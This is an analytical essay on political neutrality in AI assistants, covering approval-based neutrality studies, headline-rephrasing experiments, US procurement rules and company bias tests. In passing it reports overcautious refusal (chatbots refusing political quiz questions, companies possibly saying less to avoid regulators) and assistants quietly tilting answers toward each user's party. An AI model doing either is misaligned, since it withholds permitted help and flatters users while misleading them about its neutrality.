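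It's not known whether people notice when an assistant leans toward their side. In the Princeton audit, participants read the answers before sharing them, but the researchers used AI models, not the participants, to rate the slant. Jain and colleagues did ask people to rate the answers, but showed them the personalised and ordinary versions together. Someone using ChatGPT at home sees only one version and may assume everyone else gets the same one.

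There is also little evidence on whether the shift makes people feel the assistant is on their side. Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment were more satisfied with a chatbot from their own party that agreed with them than with the less predictable ones, but that chatbot announced its party at the start. People also tend to approve of one-sided answers in their favour, but they can like an answer without seeing its source as an ally. If the shift is as small as the Princeton audit suggests, a Democrat and a Republican could read slightly different answers and both simply conclude that ChatGPT is sensible and fair.

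Users would be more likely to notice an assistant's political lean if they had chosen it themselves. Free Systems' *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* argues that companies should let people explicitly choose a model's political bias instead of quietly personalising its answers. It also quotes Trump administration guidance that developers should not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". Someone who picks a conservative setting would at least know why the answers sound conservative. But they might also be more likely to think of the assistant as a fellow conservative than someone whose answers had shifted without their knowledge.

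## What answers do opposing sides both accept as neutral?

Instead of personalising answers for Democrats and Republicans, an assistant could give everyone the same answer and hope both sides accept it as neutral. Asking readers whether an answer leans left or right doesn't fully test whether they accept it. For example, a refusal to discuss abortion has no slant but satisfies hardly anyone. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore define neutrality by how much people on each side approve of an answer. They tested this definition on 7,434 Americans.

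### Equal approval, but as high as possible

Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposed surveying each side of a dispute and choosing the answer with "maximum equal approval". The idea comes from Wikipedia, whose editors try to describe a dispute so that all the major participants agree the text is fair and presents their views accurately.

The 2026 definition finds this answer in two steps. The first is to discard any answer if another one would please one side more without pleasing the other side less. The second is to choose, from the answers that remain, the one with the smallest gap in approval between the sides. As a formula:

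$$y^*_x = \arg\min_{y \in P(x)} \left| s_1(x,y) - s_2(x,y) \right|$$

Here $x$ is the user's question, $y$ is a possible answer, and $s_1(x,y)$ and $s_2(x,y)$ are each side's average approval of that answer. $P(x)$, the Pareto frontier, is the set of answers that remain after the first step. "Arg min" means the answer that makes the expression after it as small as possible, and $y^*_x$ is that answer, the neutral one.

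In the experiment, people rated their agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response". Strong disagreement counted as 0, neither agreeing nor disagreeing as 0.5, agreement as 0.75 and strong agreement as 1. These are the average scores for five of the eight kinds of answer that Stray and colleagues tested:

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
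| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.28 |

Grok's default answer and GPT's balanced answer have the same gap, but approval of the balanced answer is 0.08 higher on both sides, so the first step eliminates Grok's answer. The other four answers pass. For example, replacing GPT's default answer with the balanced one would raise approval by 0.08 among conservatives but lower it by 0.03 among liberals. The balanced answer has the smallest gap of the four, so it is the neutral one. Without the first step, an answer that both sides hated equally would count as perfectly neutral.

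The researchers applied the test to each issue separately rather than to averages across issues. This makes a big difference for Grok, whose average gap is small because larger gaps in opposite directions offset each other. Its answers were more popular with the liberal side on abortion, affirmative action and universal basic income, and with the conservative side on deportation, transgender athletes and taxing the wealthy. Grok's default answers passed the first step on only one of the 20 issues and were never the neutral answer.

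The definition can only identify the best of the answers tried, so a ninth kind of answer might have beaten all eight. How the gap is measured seems to matter less, since the balanced answer won equally often when Stray and colleagues used the ratio of the two scores instead of the difference, or only the less satisfied side's score.

### Testing the definition on 20 issues

The 20 issues were mostly disputes about values, such as gun control, school vouchers and the death penalty. For each issue, the researchers took ten questions from Reddit posts and lightly edited them (they had to write one themselves). The questions ranged from neutral ones, such as whether abortion should be legal, to loaded ones from both sides, such as "Why isn't affirmative action racist?"

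Each of the 200 questions got eight answers of about 150 words, for 1,600 answers in total. Five were the default answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT-5.4 also wrote one answer for each side, stating that side's arguments as facts, and then condensed the two into a balanced answer. The balanced answer gave each side a paragraph of the same length, in an order that varied, and ended with the trade-offs. An ordinary user wouldn't get this balanced answer without asking for it.

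Participants each gave their position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. Stray and colleagues grouped people by these positions instead of by party. Most participants took the liberal side on some issues and the conservative side on others, so grouping by party would often have put them on the wrong side of an issue.

The balanced answer was the neutral one on 12 of the 20 issues (60%), GPT's and Gemini's default answers on three each, and Claude's on two. Every issue had at least one answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides. This is better than Stray feared in 2025, when he suggested that the best possible answer about whether the war in Gaza is a genocide might win the approval of only 20% of people on each side, though the new study didn't include that question. But an average of 0.68 is a little short of "agree", so people found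 the balanced answers acceptable rather than impressive.

Results for individual issues are also less certain than the overall averages. Each kind of answer got about 186 ratings per issue, or 93 per side if the sides were equally large. If those ratings had a standard deviation of 0.3, each side's score would have a margin of error of about 0.06, which is larger than many of the gaps that decide the winner. Some of the 12 wins and eight losses could therefore be due to chance. The overall averages use 20 times as many ratings, so their margin of error would be about 0.014.

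All the default answers except Grok's were more popular with the liberal side, by 0.06 (Claude) to 0.12 (GPT). But on school vouchers and hate speech, most of the defaults were more popular with conservatives. Models released since then may lean differently.

### What balance costs

People gave their highest scores to answers that argued only for their own side. The balanced answer scored about 8% lower in both groups, with approval of 0.68 instead of 0.74 among conservatives and 0.69 instead of 0.75 among liberals. If this gap is too large, a user might switch to a more agreeable assistant. GPT's default answer scored about 19% lower than the own-side answer among conservatives, but only 4% lower among liberals.

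Approval dropped much more on some issues, by 26% among conservatives on abortion and by 14% among liberals on shifting money from the police to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people disapproving of any answer that includes the other side. That seems likely for someone who considers abortion to be killing. But the balanced answer also had much less room for each side's case, so some people may have disapproved because it left out arguments that the one-sided answer included. Testing a 300-word balanced answer, with as much on each side as the one-sided answers had, would help separate these explanations.

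People on both sides approved less of answers to politically charged questions than of answers to neutral ones, especially when the answers were the models' defaults. A charged question often contains a claim that the other side rejects. If someone asks "Why isn't affirmative action considered racist?", an assistant that accepts the implication that it is racist may annoy supporters of affirmative action, and one that disputes it may annoy opponents. However, the participants hadn't asked these questions themselves, and a person who has just typed an angry question about immigration might react more strongly to a balanced reply than someone reading the exchange for a survey.

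### Do people prefer neutral answers to ones they agree with?

In Stray and colleagues' study, people preferred answers that agreed with them, which seems to contradict the earlier study of perceived slant by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall. In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) reports Hall's view that people preferred neutral answers even to ones that matched their party.

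The two studies asked about different things. Hall and his colleagues measured the quality of an answer, and a person can approve of an argument while recognising that it is a poor guide to the debate. When Stray and colleagues asked whether an answer was fair, balanced answers scored no more than 2% lower on average than one-sided ones, so the penalty for balance almost disappears when the question is about fairness. But balanced answers still didn't score higher, so the wording of the question can't be the full explanation.

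The studies also differed in how they decided which answers were neutral. Stray and colleagues instructed GPT to argue for one side or both. Hall and his colleagues relied on readers, who may not notice the slant in an answer they strongly agree with. *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall's own account, adds that Republicans thought more highly of Republican-leaning answers than Democrats and independents did, and Democrats thought more highly of Democratic-leaning ones. Agreement therefore mattered in that study too, though less than whether an answer seemed slanted.

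The most interesting difference is that Hall's claim concerns answers that match a person's party, while Stray and colleagues looked at answers that match a person's position on the issue. Suppose that 70% of Republicans take the conservative side on an issue and 30% take the liberal side, and that they rate answers just as the two sides did in the table above. Republicans' average approval would then be:

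- Conservative answer: 0.7 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 0.48 = 0.66
- Balanced answer: 0.7 × 0.68 + 0.3 × 0.69 = 0.68

Republicans would on average prefer the balanced answer, even though the majority, who take the conservative side, prefer the conservative one. The rest dislike the conservative answer so much that they pull its average below that of the balanced answer. The conservative answer would have the higher average only if more than about 78% of Republicans took the conservative side. Both studies could therefore be right, although nobody has tested this explanation on the original data.

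Both studies suggest that most people readily accept a balanced answer. This fits the earlier experiment, in which 66 readers trusted moderate answers about as much as answers that shared their politics. The evidence that people actively want to hear the other side is weaker. Users would probably still slightly prefer an assistant that always agreed with them.

### Softer words or a different frame

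Balanced answers, including Westwood and colleagues' neutral ones, differ from one-sided answers in both arguments and tone. Feroz and Kunst (2026) tested wording separately in *Can AI Debias the News?*, using news headlines instead of assistants' answers.

They started with ten opinion headlines and short descriptions from MSNBC, a liberal American news channel, choosing the ones that conservatives had trusted least in a preliminary test. OpenAI's o3-mini then rewrote them. In the first experiment, it could only replace emotional words with milder ones. For example, "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act" became "Trump's new criticism of the Civil Rights Act". Each of 176 conservatives saw some original headlines and some edited ones. The edits had no detectable effect on how biased, trustworthy or complete the headlines seemed, or on how willing people were to consider the writer's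 view.

In the second experiment, the model could also rephrase whole sentences. A headline that had called Trump's order a "license to discriminate" now described it as "viewed as permitting discrimination", which presents the accusation as something critics believe. This time, the 176 conservatives trusted the edited headlines more, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, and found them less biased and slightly more complete. The 172 liberals also trusted the edited headlines more, by 0.16 points, even though the edits removed their side's language.

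These results may not show that neutral wording raises trust in both parties, because the instructions told the model to match "a conservative communication style". Part of the effect on conservatives may come from hearing their own side's way of speaking. When other conservatives compared the original and rephrased versions side by side, they judged 38% of the time that a factual claim had changed, compared with 24% for the word swaps. The results held after Feroz and Kunst adjusted for how similar in meaning each pair seemed. They tested only headlines from one liberal outlet, so it isn't known whether liberals would respond the same way to rephrased headlines from a conservative one.

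People who identified strongly as conservative or liberal responded about as much to the rephrasing as those who identified weakly. General trust in the media predicted people's responses better. The effects were largest among people who trusted the media least, perhaps because they had expected the headlines to be more slanted.

The researchers also had AI models simulate the participants, using each real person's age, race, gender and attitudes. Six OpenAI models all predicted that swapping words would make conservatives trust the headlines more and that rephrasing would work best on people with strong political identities. Both predictions were wrong. Stray and colleagues suggest using simulated respondents to test new answers cheaply, after checking them against their survey data. The headline experiments give a good reason for that check, since a company that relied on simulated readers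 alone might soften an assistant's vocabulary and wrongly conclude that it had solved the problem.

### Objections to judging neutrality by approval

People can approve of an answer that is wrong. Stray and colleagues reply that they chose disputes about values, which have no single correct answer, and that people will object to misleading arguments from the other side. If an answer exaggerates the harm done by a higher minimum wage, supporters of the increase should rate it lower. They expect this to push answers toward accuracy, but leave testing this to future work.

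This reply works best for errors that help one side and does little about errors that both sides like. Some of the economic misconceptions in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, for example, have supporters in both parties. Suppose that an accurate answer about rent control scores 0.60 with both sides and a misleading but popular one scores 0.70. The definition would then discard the accurate answer at the first step. Feroz and Kunst's method has the same problem, as they acknowledge, because rephrasing could increase trust in false headlines as well as true ones.

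Someone also has to decide which views count as a side. Stray thinks that including the case for a flat Earth in an answer about the Earth's shape would usually be tiresome, but that an assistant should include it for a user who believes it, in the hope that the better arguments will persuade them. Stray and colleagues want to choose views based on how many people hold them, not on how good the arguments are. One method they mention would guarantee representation to any like-minded group that makes up at least $1/k$ of the population, where $k$ is the number of sides in the answer. With four sides, the threshold would be 25%. They make an exception for cases such as incitement to violence.

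Some readers don't want balance at all. After reading a balanced answer, one participant wrote, "There is no place for school vouchers, period." Such people seem to be rare. Only 4% of balanced answers got very low ratings, compared with 7% of default answers and 14% of one-sided ones. About 10% of the people who rated a balanced answer very low complained of false balance, or roughly one in 250 of everyone who read one. Many more, 45%, complained that the answer was one-sided. An AI model sorted these comments, so the shares are approximate, but they suggest that a small minority still show the hostile media effect even when both sides get paragraphs of the same length.

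Stray replies to the charge of false balance that equal treatment comes from the equal dignity of the people who hold two opinions and doesn't imply that the opinions are equally good. Stray and colleagues add the practical argument that people whose views an assistant leaves out may stop using it and turn to a source that only their own side trusts. That might not persuade someone who thinks the other side's position is dangerous, but it explains why the researchers measure approval instead of the quality of the arguments.

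Their practical reason depends on whether approval leads to lasting trust, and there is little evidence that it does. Participants who approved of an answer also tended to say that they could trust the AI and would use it again, although these two statements scored lower than most of the others. But people gave these ratings within minutes, after reading a single answer on an issue from an AI whose name they didn't know. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day knows who made it and may have heard a politician call it biased. Over time, people may become irritated by balanced answers, or they may come to value them more. Researchers could test this by giving people either a balanced or an agreeable assistant for several weeks, much as Velez and colleagues did with their quiet persuader, and recording who keeps using it.

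## Should assistants present themselves as politically neutral?

People on opposite sides of an issue will mostly accept the same balanced answer, but a company still has to decide whether its assistant should give one by default, and whether to tell users that the assistant takes no side. These decisions are separate, because a company can leave its assistant's neutrality unadvertised or claim a neutrality that the assistant's answers don't show.

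### Four ways to answer one question

Suppose someone asks an assistant whether the United States should tax carbon emissions. A company could choose between at least four policies, which would produce something like this:

| Policy | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| Withhold opinions | An explanation of how a carbon tax works, and a polite refusal to judge whether it's a good idea |
| Give a balanced answer | The case for the tax (polluters pay, and find the cheapest ways to cut emissions) and the case against it (fuel costs more, which hurts people who have to drive), with no verdict |
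| Disclose a known lean | An answer that mildly favours the tax, with a note that readers in both parties have found the assistant's answers on climate policy left-leaning |
| Offer partisan assistants | An argument for the tax from a progressive assistant or against it from a conservative one, depending on which the user picked |

An assistant can combine the first two by setting out both cases and declining to choose. Withholding alone may not help the user much. When Brookings gave seven chatbots two quizzes that place people on a political scale, Gemini refused every question, saying that an AI has no political beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also refused often, and sometimes picked an option while insisting that the choice was arbitrary. Such responses are reasonable for a quiz about the assistant's own preferences, but they would be useless to someone trying to understand a carbon tax.

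Personalised answers don't fit any of the four policies. If memory shifts an assistant's answers toward each user's party, as it seems to do slightly with ChatGPT, users get a political slant they didn't choose and weren't told about.

### What the US government requires from its suppliers

President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", they should be nonpartisan tools, and developers should not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless users ask for them or can easily find out about them. The order doesn't apply to sales to other customers.

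The neutrality principle bans only judgements that developers build in on purpose, so it may not cover the left lean that readers see in most assistants, which could be an accident of training. The order also lets companies meet the transparency requirement by disclosing, for example, test results or the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. The principle's call for "neutral, nonpartisan tools" seems to rule out selling the government a model with a deliberate lean, although a literal reading of the disclosure provision might allow it if the supplier disclosed the lean.

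*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), guidance from the president's budget director, explains how agencies should apply the order. For every language model they buy, agencies have to request the developer's acceptable use policy, a document summarising the model's training or test scores, user guides, and a way to report answers that violate the principles. They can ask for the results of the supplier's own bias tests, but they don't have to. Vought mentions pairs of prompts on political topics as one possible way to test for bias. He doesn't define political bias or set a passing score, so a model could qualify without anyone measuring which way it leans. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget director extends it.

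In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, drafted a contract clause that mentioned "ideological dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the June draft dropped the reference to DEI but kept the principles. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the final policy, effective October 19, mostly drops the principles too, along with the ban on partisan judgements. It requires contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to get their models to answer factual questions accurately and objectively.

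But the new clause also lets the government test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, and suspend a model at any time. Suppliers therefore can't know in advance exactly what their models will be tested for. A day after the clause took effect, the Pentagon instead told its own buyers that following the White House's principles was mandatory. The instruction came with contract templates that buyers can adapt to the risk of each purchase (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

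### How Anthropic and OpenAI test their models

Under the policy in Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Claude should not volunteer political opinions. When asked, it should make the best case for most viewpoints, in terms their supporters would recognise. It should represent several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus", such as on whether to tax carbon, but not on whether carbon emissions warm the planet. Anthropic has also trained its models toward certain character traits, including answering so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal.

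The policy covers only Anthropic's own products. Businesses that build on Claude can set it up to reflect their own values, within Anthropic's usage rules, so the same model could be neutral in one app and partisan in another.

To test its models, Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair makes the same kind of request from two opposing political perspectives, such as one for an essay in favour of a policy and one for an essay against it. Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then judged whether the two answers were equally helpful, detailed and well supported. A model that wrote three careful paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. These were the results in November 2025:

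| Model | Even-handedness | Tested with a system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

Claude's system prompt included instructions to be even-handed, and Anthropic found that system prompts can noticeably change a model's score. GPT-5 might therefore have scored higher with one, although Gemini came first without one. These models are old now, and Anthropic focused on American politics, so the ranking matters less than what the test can and can't detect.

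Each prompt in a pair already takes a side, so the test mostly measures whether a model treats two kinds of user equally well. A model could write equally good essays for and against a carbon tax and still favour the tax when someone asks about it neutrally. This could explain why Grok scored 96% even though readers placed it furthest left of the major models at around the same time (perhaps in a different version).

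Andrew Hall, one of the researchers who ran that study of readers, objects in *AI’s Political Architecture* that companies shouldn't grade themselves. A model might not detect biases it shares with the model it is judging, and AI ratings often differ from what people perceive. The public is also unlikely to trust a company's verdict on its own product. (Hall is a paid adviser to Meta, which makes Llama.)

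Anthropic has partly dealt with the first problem by publishing its prompts and grading instructions, and by repeating some of the grading with OpenAI's GPT-5. The two models agreed on whether the responses were even-handed in 92% of pairs, compared with 85% agreement among human graders in a similar test. But the models could agree with each other and still both miss bias that people would notice.

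The graders also disagreed about evasive answers. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them sounded neutral and helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. This contributed to a large gap between the graders' scores for Llama, so a model's result can change a lot depending on whether graders count an evasive answer as neutral.

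OpenAI has its own test for political bias. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that OpenAI found less political bias in GPT-5 than in any of its earlier models. Hall credits OpenAI with distinguishing five kinds of bias, but Brookings points out that the company gave little detail about how it developed its 500 prompts and no way for others to reproduce the work.

Both companies published these tests while the Trump administration was campaigning against "woke AI", and Fortune (2025) links Anthropic's announcement to that campaign. The campaign may explain why the companies publicized the tests, but it probably doesn't explain the whole policy. Anthropic reports that it began training for these traits in early 2024 and has published bias assessments since February 2025, several months before the order.

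OpenAI also publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. An earlier version endorsed "intellectual freedom", by which OpenAI meant that AI should let people explore and debate without arbitrary restrictions. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* reports that this version also banned developers from presenting an assistant as neutral while secretly using it to push an agenda. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, so the ban has probably survived in some form.

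### Claiming to be neutral and being neutral

An assistant or its maker can signal to users that it takes no side by withholding an opinion, giving a balanced answer or publishing a bias test. A company can also just claim that its assistant is neutral, but that claim takes no effort to make and can easily be wrong.

Musk has promised to make Grok "politically neutral". In July 2025, a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it named misinformation and disinformation. Musk apologised for the "idiotic response" and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day's version named birth rates below replacement level. Brookings cites a New York Times analysis that found more than half of Grok's answers to a set of political questions moved to the right between the May and July versions. When an owner rewrites an answer because he dislikes it, users have little reason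 to believe that the change made the assistant more neutral, even if he sincerely believes it did.

The fix didn't work consistently, either. On one of Brookings' two quizzes, Grok had moved clearly to the right since an earlier test, but on the other its result was "establishment liberal".

Conservative branding is no more reliable. Truth Search, the chatbot of Trump's social network Truth Social, cited only a handful of outlets, all conservative-leaning, but its answers placed it on the left in both quizzes. This is probably because it runs on technology from Perplexity, a mainstream AI search company. Gab's Arya fitted its conservative label much better. It landed at the far right of one quiz, and when asked to rate the parties from 0 to 100, it gave Democrats 20 and Republicans 70. Nearly all the other chatbots gave both parties 50 or refused. But Arya changed its answers to 42.5% of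 the questions when Brookings repeated them.

A user who relied only on the companies' statements would therefore have been misled about Truth Search and perhaps about Grok. The quizzes are a crude measure, since they force a chatbot to choose between fixed options. Still, they show that a company may fail to give its chatbot the political lean it wants.

### A source that both sides can use

Stray and colleagues argue that neutrality is useful because it keeps the trust of people who disagree. Two coworkers arguing about a carbon tax could ask the same assistant how the tax would affect fuel prices, and both accept the answer. If one uses a progressive assistant and the other a conservative one, they have another thing to argue about. Stray and colleagues see good arguments for AI designed for activism, but they think the public also needs several neutral models that are widely used and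 broadly trusted.

The second argument for neutrality is that the largest AI companies can influence a great many people. Nearly half of American adults use ChatGPT, and even its ordinary answers may nudge opinions in one direction. Its users are of every political persuasion and most came for help with something else, unlike the readers of a partisan newspaper, many of whom chose it for its lean.

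The United States once used a similar argument to regulate broadcasting. From 1949 to 1987, the Fairness Doctrine required radio and television stations to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. Hall explains that this was partly because broadcast frequencies were scarce, so listeners couldn't count on a rival station to supply what another left out. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because a company can launch a rival chatbot using another company's model, as Truth Social did. ChatGPT has its reach because so many people choose to use it, and they could choose something else.

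### Can an assistant be neutral at all?

Fisher and colleagues, who ran the experiment with hidden partisan instructions, argue in another 2025 paper that perfect neutrality is impossible. According to Brookings' summary of their reasons, models learn from text that contains political biases, users add political signals, and even a moderate position is a political position. For example, an assistant that recommends a small carbon tax as a compromise opposes everyone who wants no tax.

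Balanced answers only partly avoid this problem. For example, an answer that gives the arguments for a carbon tax and for doing nothing leaves out the views of people who would prefer to ban coal.

Fisher and colleagues conclude that companies should approximate neutrality. Their suggestions include refusing some political questions, presenting all reasonable viewpoints and labelling biased answers as non-neutral. This seems right, since an assistant can be more or less neutral even if none is perfectly so. When Westwood and colleagues told models to be neutral, readers saw less slant, a useful improvement even if some slant remained. But these approximations leave a lot to the company's judgement, especially about which viewpoints are reasonable.

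Hall argues that neutrality tends to favour the status quo. The United States has no federal carbon tax, so if an assistant leaves everyone undecided, nothing changes, which suits opponents of the tax better than supporters. Harrison reports that Hall sees this as a kind of slant that could alienate some users. Hall sees no clean solution, and advises companies to decide which values they won't compromise on and where they are willing to be neutral.

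### When balance gets the facts wrong

An assistant can also mislead people by treating a factual question as a matter of opinion. Hall says assistants should describe the trade-offs and main perspectives when a question depends on competing values, but state the conclusion when the evidence is overwhelming. An assistant could therefore say plainly that carbon emissions warm the planet, then give both sides of the debate over taxing them.

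Deciding which questions are settled is difficult because people may disagree about that along party lines. In Allyn's (2025) NPR report, the technologist Sahota wonders whether a statement about the importance of measles vaccination now counts as politically charged. An assistant would have to hedge about vaccines if it treated every such statement as political, but it would seem biased to people who reject the evidence if it treated none of them that way. Hall doesn't expect companies to get this right at first and wants them to explain how they decide.

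Companies might also have their assistants say less if a refusal is safer for the company than an answer that a regulator might call biased. Many people believe that broadcasters did this under the Fairness Doctrine, staying away from controversial subjects so that they wouldn't have to give airtime to everyone with a view.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out two months after Trump's order, refused Brookings' quiz questions far more often than the previous version did. It seems to have become more reluctant to give its own opinions but not to discuss politics in general, since it refused only 3% of political requests in Anthropic's own test.

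### Who decides what counts as neutral?

A government that requires neutrality also has to define it, and can do so in its own favour. Trump's order calls DEI one of the "most pervasive and destructive" ideologies in AI and names no ideology associated with the right. Its description of DEI includes false information about race and sex, but also the use of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. An official could therefore read the order as forbidding an assistant to list discrimination, alongside education and occupation, as a possible cause of racial wage gaps, even though that answer would be balanced by most standards.

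Supporters can reply that the order responds to real failures. It cites, for example, a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Founding Fathers, in its images. If most assistants lean left, a fair correction will mainly affect left-leaning answers, and that alone doesn't make it partisan. Vought's guidance also leaves DEI out of its wording of the neutrality principle. This defence would be more convincing if the government had adopted a test that could also detect a right-wing lean.

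The threat of losing contracts could affect the answers ordinary users see, because companies often sell much the same model to everyone. The American Bazaar quotes Ryan Hauser of the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, who calls ideological neutrality in AI models "unworkable" and expects companies to change their models' speech to suit "the political requirements of the moment". There isn't much evidence of this so far; Brookings found no such shift in the mainstream chatbots other than Grok. But future presidents will have the same powers, and a Democratic administration could interpret "unsolicited ideological content" quite differently.

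Governments could avoid defining neutrality themselves by asking the public, as Stray and colleagues did, or by requiring companies to publish what their models do and letting buyers judge. Vought's guidance is closer to the second approach, because it mostly requires documents.

### Telling users about a lean

If an assistant's answers lean politically and its maker knows it, claiming neutrality is misleading. People are harder to persuade when they have a reason to suspect bias, so a false assurance of neutrality might make them easier to persuade. The honest alternative is to tell them which way the assistant leans.

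DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment comes close to testing both a claim of neutrality and a disclosure. Their undirected warning, which mentioned efforts to reduce bias, was roughly what a cautious company would say about itself. It hardly changed how persuasive ChatGPT was, so it doesn't seem to have made people less wary, though a bolder claim of neutrality might do so.

Warnings that ChatGPT leaned toward the other party made it up to 28% less persuasive. A disclosure from OpenAI could have a smaller effect, because people may give the company credit for honesty, or a larger one, because it has no obvious reason to invent a bias in its own product.

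That loss of persuasion isn't always good for users. In that experiment, ChatGPT was arguing against economic misconceptions, so the people who discounted it were more likely to keep a mistaken belief. If an answer about a carbon tax came with a note about the assistant's left lean, a Republican might weigh the arguments more carefully, or might dismiss an accurate estimate of the tax's effect on fuel prices.

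Disclosures would also have to be specific, because an assistant's lean varies by topic. On school vouchers, most of the default answers that Stray and colleagues tested were more popular with conservatives. A general "left-leaning" label would mislead readers about those answers.

Hall suggests that companies state, in the technical documents they publish with each model, when it defaults to neutrality, when it asserts a factual conclusion and how it handles uncertainty. Independent organisations would check that these descriptions are clear and true, without ruling on which answers are right. These disclosures would help journalists and government buyers, but hardly anyone reads such documents before asking an assistant a political question, so most users would need to see them in the conversation.

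Researchers could test how people respond to claims of neutrality and disclosures of bias by showing everyone the same answers from an assistant and varying only a line above them. Some participants would read that the company claims neutrality, others would read that it discloses a lean toward one party, and the rest would see no line. If some participants saw a disclosed lean toward their own party and others saw one toward the opposing party, researchers could also learn whether disclosure makes people more careful with answers they like.

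### Choosing an openly partisan assistant

Companies could stop trying to please everyone and offer assistants with different politics. Hall told Harrison that this seems like a good idea because it lowers the stakes, since no company would dictate values to everyone and people would feel less coerced. It also removes the problem of false claims of neutrality, because someone who chooses a progressive assistant won't be surprised when it supports a carbon tax.

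American newspapers were once openly partisan. Hall cites research by Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin showing that almost 90% of the urban dailies that covered politics in 1870 advertised their connection to a party. As printing became cheaper and journalism more professional, papers began to compete on neutral facts as well as ideology, so a partisan market can become less partisan without anyone requiring it. But cable television and the internet later brought partisan news back, and some social networks now have a clear political identity, with progressives on Bluesky and Trump's supporters on Truth Social.

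Hall worries that people who choose an AI because it shares their values may hear only what they already believe. Brookings argues more firmly that building conservative alternatives to the mainstream chatbots will polarise people further. People approve slightly more of answers on their own side, which suggests that partisan assistants would find customers, but this evidence doesn't show how many people would leave an assistant they are used to. A partisan assistant also has to be good at everything else, as Arya's unreliability shows.

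An openly partisan source might reach people that a neutral one can't. Stray and colleagues mention Wehr and Lederach's research on "insider-partial" mediators, who have close ties to a conflict and can sometimes help resolve it even though they aren't neutral. By analogy, a conservative who dismisses ChatGPT's figures on climate change as liberal might accept the same figures from a conservative assistant, which would have no obvious reason to exaggerate them. Stray and colleagues suggest future research on whether an AI system can be openly aligned with one view and still be broadly trusted.

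The closest evidence, an experiment by Kim and colleagues, is discouraging. A chatbot that spoke for people's own party but disagreed with them hardly changed their positions, and it satisfied them less than one that agreed. A human mediator can risk annoying people because they know the mediator and need the dispute to end. A company selling a conservative assistant to conservatives, though, would face commercial pressure to make it agree with them.
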